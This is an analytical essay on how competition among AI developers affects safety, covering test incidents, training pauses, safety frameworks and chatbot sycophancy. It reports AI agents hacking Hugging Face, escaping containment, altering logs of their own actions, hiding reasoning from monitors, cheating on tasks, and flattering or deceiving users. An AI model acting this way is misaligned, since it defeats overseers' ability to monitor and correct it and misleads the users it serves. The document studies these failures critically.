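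Better precautions would very probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI had a system that monitors its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT can make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in this kind of test. OpenAI worked out both figures itself, knowing what to look for.

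Only the third of these, harm, is present here, and it is unusual because it came from the testing itself. OpenAI was not rushing this model to market and had not cut short any pre-release testing.

### Did competition play a part?

OpenAI blames the attack on faults in training, missing safeguards and poor communication between teams. It does not mention pressure from a rival or a deadline, but a company that expects lawsuits has little reason to disclose it. Wijk and colleagues can't determine whether such pressure played a part, because they studied what the agents did and not how OpenAI's managers made their decisions. Restarting the tests within days looks like haste, but OpenAI may have done so because it thought it had repaired an ordinary software fault.

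The best argument for a link to competition is that precautions take computing power away from research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A developer with 120 chips could use 100 for research and 20 for monitoring, or use all 120 for research and get a fifth more done. That is tempting when a lead lasts a few months. But a monopolist would also like to save chips, and nobody has shown that OpenAI left the monitor off for this reason. It had left off other safeguards to see what its models could do without them.

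Other developers ran similar risks. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September that companies often run models internally before much safety testing and without the safeguards that protect the public. He called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not tie it to any particular one (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged such gaps. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests without the monitoring used for its public versions. Anthropic had accidentally given the models internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

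Several competitors may make the same mistake because they are under the same pressure or because they all underestimated the same new danger. The second explanation is plausible here, since companies had long treated a model's release as the main point of risk and had their strongest safeguards there.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he called the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI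 Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that he also alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found.

California could win without showing that competition influenced OpenAI, because its case is about what the company knew, did and promised. Florida made the race an explicit part of its complaint in June. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general said OpenAI and Altman had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids". A court would have to see internal messages and plans to judge this accusation about motive. If the California case produces such documents, they could be the best evidence yet on whether rivals affected OpenAI's decisions about safety.

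### Models that companies delayed

Developers have also held models back, sometimes while a rival was moving ahead. In 2019, before it had much commercial competition, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. Its attitude to that episode later changed. In March 2025 its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, accused it of "rewriting history" about GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the company's new statement of its approach leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

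Competition had not ended such delays by summer 2025, when OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model. Altman wanted more time for safety tests because the company could not take the model back once people had copies. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, the second delay came in the same week that Moonshot released a rival model, Kimi K2. OpenAI released its model that August. Because the model was free, a few weeks' delay meant little lost revenue.

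The delay of Astra in 2026 was a harder test because the model was meant to be OpenAI's next leading product. On 7 August, the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, because the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's own policy required this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such a risk.

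Customers could use Astra by 23 October, eleven weeks later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the original release date, so the delay may have been longer or shorter. Astra was close behind Anthropic's best model on the scores Willison listed that day, so a delay of roughly this length evidently did not stop OpenAI from competing, though it may have affected sales.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and admitted "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Starting in April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

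OpenAI's first pause was too short. On 20 September, about a month after the company announced better controls, another agent escaped its test environment and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI again stopped running its most capable models. This time it promised to run more attacks on its own defences before restarting. A longer round of such tests in August might well have found the gap, but here too there is no direct evidence that a rival's progress made OpenAI restart when it did.

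These pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no developer slows down while its rivals are moving. They fit the assurance game better. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and states were demanding documents from OpenAI, so a company that carried on as if nothing had happened might have lost more than one that stopped for a few weeks. The two also paused at around the same time, so neither lost as much ground as it would have by pausing alone. Nolan describes them as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

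Both pauses followed accidents, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and more serious preventive controls. A company that pauses after a public scandal may still do nothing about a danger that only its own staff have seen.

### Models too dangerous to sell

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They described models that were hard or impossible to contain in tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted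 the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. The employees' fears are not evidence that either company has released something it should have withheld. If anything, the existence of powerful unreleased models shows that the companies don't release everything as soon as it works.

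A developer can still use a withheld model for research, though, so withholding it does not take it out of the race. One proposal in Mills's report is for companies to keep frontier models internal and sell only products made with them. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would not prevent another accident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved an internal model. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Under the proposal, outsiders would also see less of the most dangerous systems. A long gap before a release can therefore mean that a company is being cautious or that it has found a more valuable use for its model.

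### Could better tools explain the speed?

Release dates would have moved closer together even without rivals, because developers have more staff and computing power than in 2023 and AI now does part of the research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a company that waits for the same amount of improvement before each release will release about twice as often without becoming less cautious.

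Testing has also become faster. OpenAI told the Financial Times in 2025 that automated tests had helped it shorten its evaluations. In a description of its external testing, OpenAI says it also lets outside testers start on early versions of a model, so they have more time than the days between the final version and the launch. However, an early version may behave differently from the final one.

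Automation is unlikely to account for the whole fall in testing time from six months to less than a week. Even if software could instantly do nine tenths of the testing that GPT-4 received, the same people would still need about 18 days to do the rest. OpenAI could have shortened that by adding testers, but those who spoke to the Financial Times complained of having too few resources. They also reported that they were checking less than before, which better tools alone would not explain.

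Automated testing has its own weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records to analyse, and had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, some agents looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. Investigators found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the records they checked. A developer that uses AI to speed up testing needs to know how often the AI tester is wrong, and finding out takes people and time.

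Better tools could let a company test a model in a week, but they don't explain why it would stop then, when it could learn far more by using them for six months. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 at a time when no other company had released a model as good. Rivalry is a likely reason testing has become shorter since then, but even a monopolist would have an incentive to release early, because customers are waiting to pay for each new model.

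## Do companies' safety promises survive competition?

The leading American developers have all published policies on when a model would be too dangerous to train or release. Competition has helped weaken the most demanding promise in some of these policies, which was to stop if safeguards weren't ready, even if competitors continued. Less demanding promises, such as testing for dangerous abilities and publishing the results, have survived and spread, although companies keep them unevenly.

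### What a safety framework commits a company to

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most take an if-then form, in which the company names a capability that could cause a disaster, decides what evidence would show that a model has it, and promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further.

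OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that might lead to one: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, where a model could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. It promised to halt development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

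OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, which executives can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the executives. OpenAI can also rewrite the policy. A framework is therefore less binding than a contract, since a company can interpret a threshold narrowly or change the text. But if a company openly breaks its framework, employees, journalists and courts can hold it to what it wrote. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 because its policy required it to, so a framework can slow even a leading product.

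### If a rival is less careful

Suppose a company sells a model that will help anyone build a biological weapon. People who want that help can now get it, so a second company's safeguards prevent less harm, but they still block some legitimate questions from biologists. A model's "marginal risk" is the danger it adds to what is already available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all written this idea into their frameworks.

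OpenAI announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). Under the full policy, OpenAI can do this only after confirming that the rival has released such a system and judging that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly admit that it is lowering them and keep them stronger than the rival's.

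A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a similar exception. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, the company wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that some of its protections would be effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". If similar models elsewhere have few safeguards, Google can take that into account when deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, because, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

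This reasoning works for one company facing one careless rival with an equally capable model, but it fails when several companies use it. If A lowers its safeguards because B has none, B can later point to A and argue that adding safeguards would achieve little. Each would be right about its own marginal risk, but anyone who wanted help with a weapon would have two suppliers instead of one. OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than the careless rival limits the damage, but it still lets the least careful company determine how low the others can go. The duty to announce the change may be a stronger restraint, because few companies would want to make that announcement.

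### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the May 2025 version, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger protection against theft, Anthropic would "pause training" until that protection was ready.

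Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and blames a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

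Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before any rival had forced the choice, because it expected that keeping the promise would one day harm the company and achieve nothing. Players in an assurance game do the same when they doubt that the others will cooperate.

Anthropic (2026) also based its decision on two problems that a developer without rivals would have faced. First, it said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, and by the time a longer laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Second, one company might be unable to build some of the protections it could need later. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". But in a statement to Business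 Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the change was less drastic in practice than it sounds because Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change as giving up on hard commitments, but thinks doing so openly shows more integrity than silently breaking them later.

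Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its serious rivals can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to models past a threshold, which Anthropic defines mainly as AI roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. In an amended filing for its share sale on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what its current models had done.

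These promises may soon matter, but neither obviously requires a delay. OpenAI and Google are close behind, so Anthropic can hardly have "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon build a comparable model. The other promise depends on strong evidence about every serious rival. If Anthropic were 90 per cent sure about each of three rivals, and their behaviour were independent, it would be only 73 per cent sure about all three. Uncertainty alone can therefore release Anthropic from both promises. Amodei's pacing plan calls for outside inspectors in every company, who would make the promises harder to escape.

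The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had created a lasting replacement.

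### Have companies kept the promises that remain?

In 2025, several companies published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining the delay by saying the model was still experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI published its new framework, under which, according to The Decoder, it planned to release reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

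Nobody has shown that a rival's launch caused these delays, and a late document doesn't mean the company skipped the tests. But without the reports, customers and competitors can't compare companies' precautions, so companies can't compete on safety.

Companies also dispute what their promises mean. The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the framework's requirements for using a model with that rating widely inside the company include protections against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI argued that it needed these protections only if the model could also act alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. California's law makes such disputes legal questions, so promises are harder to ignore, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

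A company can also change a promise shortly before it takes effect. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stronger security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger from that model was misuse by large numbers of ordinary users, and that theft by a few employees would barely affect that risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic was deciding how strict a standard it had to meet.

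Anthropic (2026) also admits to smaller lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. Few companies publish their own failures, so Anthropic's record may look worse than that of a company that doesn't.

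In the broadest comparison, by the Future of Life Institute, seven experts graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. No company scored above a C+. The experts complained that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C.

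These grades are partly a matter of judgement. The Future of Life Institute publishes them to put reputational pressure on companies, and it gives credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, which looks awkward in hindsight. But it also urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before using models widely within the company, and the attack came from an internal model.

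### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic replaced some of its abandoned commitments with regular risk reports. In one, Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended. METR reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

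METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had expected to argue at first that its models were safe because their capabilities were limited. Under its policy, that argument must rely more on monitoring and on evidence about the models' motives as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's review suggests that this other evidence isn't ready, and Anthropic may have little time to prepare it if its models are improving about twice as fast as before.

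The review also counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that cared only about appearances would not have shown its secrets to a critic so early. The policy requires an outside review only for heavily redacted reports on models past the AI-research threshold, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. METR published its criticisms three weeks before Anthropic said it had reached that threshold.

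### How a race to the top would work

Anthropic argues that by taking part in the race, it can change how others run it. Amodei writes that the company set out to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

Amodei's most concrete example is recruiting. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a late-2026 essay in which he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about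 what recruits care about.

A hypothetical example shows which practices could spread this way. Suppose a safety practice costs $10 million a year, and a company without it has to pay 50 recruits an extra $300,000 each to stop them joining a rival that has it. Adopting the practice would save $15 million in pay, more than it costs, so even a company that cared only about profit would adopt it. But if the practice were a pause that lost the company $1 billion in sales, saving $15 million would make almost no difference. Competition for staff should therefore spread cheap, visible precautions but do little to spread expensive ones.

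### From one company to an industry

The history of safety frameworks fits this quite well. METR developed the idea, and in September 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to adopt it. OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind became the third in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest version. Anthropic counts both later adoptions as successes that came "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's.

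Some of the copying between companies is documented. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Anthropic with the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta with some of the criteria for choosing which dangers to track. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

Governments also pushed companies to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish theirs in time for the next summit, in Paris. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025, just before the Paris summit began. The shared deadline explains that timing better than competition for recruits does. California, New York and the European Union then began to require such documents. Anthropic's example may have mattered most because it gave governments something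 workable to ask of other companies.

Outside review seems to be going the same way. Anthropic was already testing it in early 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

The Future of Life Institute found no full published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral, although Mistral is based in the European Union, which the institute considers a leader in AI safety regulation. While more companies were adopting frameworks, those that already had them were dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, but not necessarily to delaying a model in the meantime.

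### Do buyers pay for safety?

A race to the top would be much stronger if customers rewarded it, but in the most public test, the customer did not. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost the contract. The Pentagon is an unusual customer, but it wanted fewer safety limits, and those limits mainly protected other people.

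Nevertheless, Anthropic has the highest grade in the index, and Todd estimates that its revenue has been growing about three times as fast as OpenAI's. This supports Amodei's claim that a careful company can succeed, but it doesn't show that safety attracted the customers. Many may have come because Claude writes good code. Better evidence would be how customers choose between models of similar ability and price that differ in safety.

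In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tracks AI agents' behaviour and could make such comparisons easier. It includes 25 scenarios that measure how often agents cheat on their tasks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences between developers, with open-weight models doing worst overall. The table sets the tracker's results beside the Future of Life Institute's grades.

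| Developer | Overall grade, July | Grade for safety framework, July | Model tested, December | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | C+ | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | C | C | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | C | C | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | F | D | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

In a thousand runs, Grok 4.7 would cheat about 509 times and GPT-6.2 Astra 8 times. Developers under the same competitive pressure can evidently produce very different agents. The grades predict some of this, since xAI does badly on both measures, but Anthropic has better grades than OpenAI and a higher cheating rate. The cheating rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold. A buyer therefore can't infer how a model will behave from its developer's policies.

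Buyers have reason to avoid a model that cheats, because an agent that fakes a successful test leaves them with broken software. Published cheating rates could therefore affect sales, but the tracker is too new to show whether they do. Safety frameworks mostly cover harms like helping strangers build weapons, and buyers have much less reason to prefer a model because it refuses to do that.

Amodei's defence of his company's record suggests the same limit. He says that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to do what it thought was right. If so, Anthropic sometimes lost more by being careful than it gained by attracting customers and recruits, and a rival interested only in money had no reason to make the same choices.

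### Leading by example from inside the race

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and so encourages others to copy its speed as well as its precautions. This might be worthwhile if the precautions were good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "still woefully inadequate". In his view, the world gets a faster race and safety practices that won't be sufficient at the end of it.

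Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He also argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

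Gan's model allows a rough comparison between the risk a developer adds by joining the race and the good its example might do. Adding a third developer raises the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. If that developer's example made everyone's safety research 25 per cent more productive, the probability would fall to 66 per cent, still above the 53 per cent for two developers. This comparison assumes that only two developers would race without the third. But if Anthropic had stayed out, Meta and xAI might have taken its place and set a worse example.

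A better comparison may be between an Anthropic that leads and one that follows closely. Mowshowitz points out that a company can set an example from second place, and says that Amodei admits this. METR developed the idea of safety frameworks without even building a frontier model. Being near the front probably helps attract the recruits and customers on whom Amodei's argument depends. But the argument gives Anthropic little reason to be first, which it was on public scores in early December 2026.

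## What does competition for users do to their wellbeing?

A chatbot can harm its user in ways much less severe than the disasters that safety frameworks cover. It may encourage a bad decision, or take up evenings that the user would otherwise have spent with friends. Competition causes such harm only if it changes how companies design chatbots, the design changes how people use them, and that use makes people's lives worse.

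Developers design chatbots partly to bring users back, and leaked memos suggest that pressure from rivals has strengthened this motive at OpenAI. In most trials the average effects on wellbeing have been small, and some chatbots have helped people considerably. A monopolist would also cause many of the same harms, because it too earns more when people keep using its product.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

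Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, gave a fuller account.

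OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by having a model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a flattering answer can score higher than an honest one without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose the honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5.

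OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April. The release reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

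Neither account mentions a rival. A company without competitors could have made the same mistake, because it would also want to know whether users liked an update. The quick withdrawal shows that companies don't keep every feature that does well in a user test, at least when the fault is this obvious.

### Pressure to bring users back

In November 2025, The New York Times reported that the April version of ChatGPT had won OpenAI's user tests partly because people were more likely to come back to it daily. It also reported that in October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. That December, Altman declared a "code red" over Google and, according to The Wall Street Journal,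 asked for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had contributed to the trouble in April.

This is the most direct evidence that rivalry affects how OpenAI designs its chatbot, though it comes from leaks. A target for daily users isn't harmful in itself, since a company can meet it by making a more useful product. OpenAI says it doesn't try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT.

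Customers sometimes demand the more flattering product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a warmer companion. The company restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, though it removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Companies have more reason to act on such complaints when customers can switch to a competitor.

Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have raised the same question about motive. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died. The company agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026, so no jury heard her case. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died. They allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out to beat Google and later loosened its rules on conversations about suicide to keep users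 engaged. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged their son to seek help more than 100 times.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. According to New Mexico court filings that Reuters reported on in January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companion chatbots despite warnings from safety staff. Meta said the state had chosen the documents selectively.

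The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported, based on employees' recollections, that Zuckerberg said he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the employees remembered correctly, his fear of losing the next big product to a competitor made this one less safe for children.

### Training models to win an audience

Companies rarely publish what happens inside a model when they train it to please customers. El and Zou (2025) ran this kind of training on a small scale in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to Alexander's essay on multipolar traps.

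In the sales task, a small open-weight model wrote two pitches for the same Amazon product. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different biography, commented on the pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and with social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing.

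They then set each trained model against its untrained version and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or misleading content. The table gives the results for the training version that included comments.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
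| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in every row except the last, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became slightly more common.

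The percentages in El and Zou's summary sound more dramatic than the underlying changes. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, or about 31 more false posts per thousand. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the figures come from different versions of the training.

Real people responded to the sales pitches much as the simulated customers had, preferring the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). The rise in harmful content depended partly on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and education instead of biographies, deceptive selling and populism still rose by nearly a fifth on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

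The simulated customers also couldn't discover that the watch case wasn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. Real sellers face those consequences, as well as laws against deceptive advertising. More importantly, El and Zou never varied the number of rivals. Each model learned from a choice between two of its own messages, and a monopolist could train a model the same way. Their experiment is therefore evidence that training for approval can produce deception. Competition matters to the extent that it makes companies train harder for approval.

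### How much flattery do users want?

If users always preferred the more sycophantic chatbot, competition would push developers towards flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, think market forces are unlikely to solve the problem. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When given posts from an online forum whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

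In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either supported or disapproved of what they had done. People who received support rated the answers more highly, and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use the AI again. But most people would rather hear support than disapproval, and a company could design its AI to respond in ways other than these two.

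In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, of which one was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged them. About 55 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic AI, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave objective advice.

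In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as those on the market with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time.

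These findings are compatible if people like an assistant to agree with them a little but don't value further agreement. Developers would then compete to provide that much agreement and have no reason to provide more. A company might still lose users by offering much less than its rivals. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of consumers, found that 86 per cent had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77 per cent had used Google's Gemini. At least 63 per cent must have used both, so a user who dislikes one assistant's answer can often try another.

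### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed their own conflicts with a sycophantic AI rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those whose AI disapproved, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. When people wrote to the other person in a dispute, half of those who had used a sycophantic AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had used a critical one.

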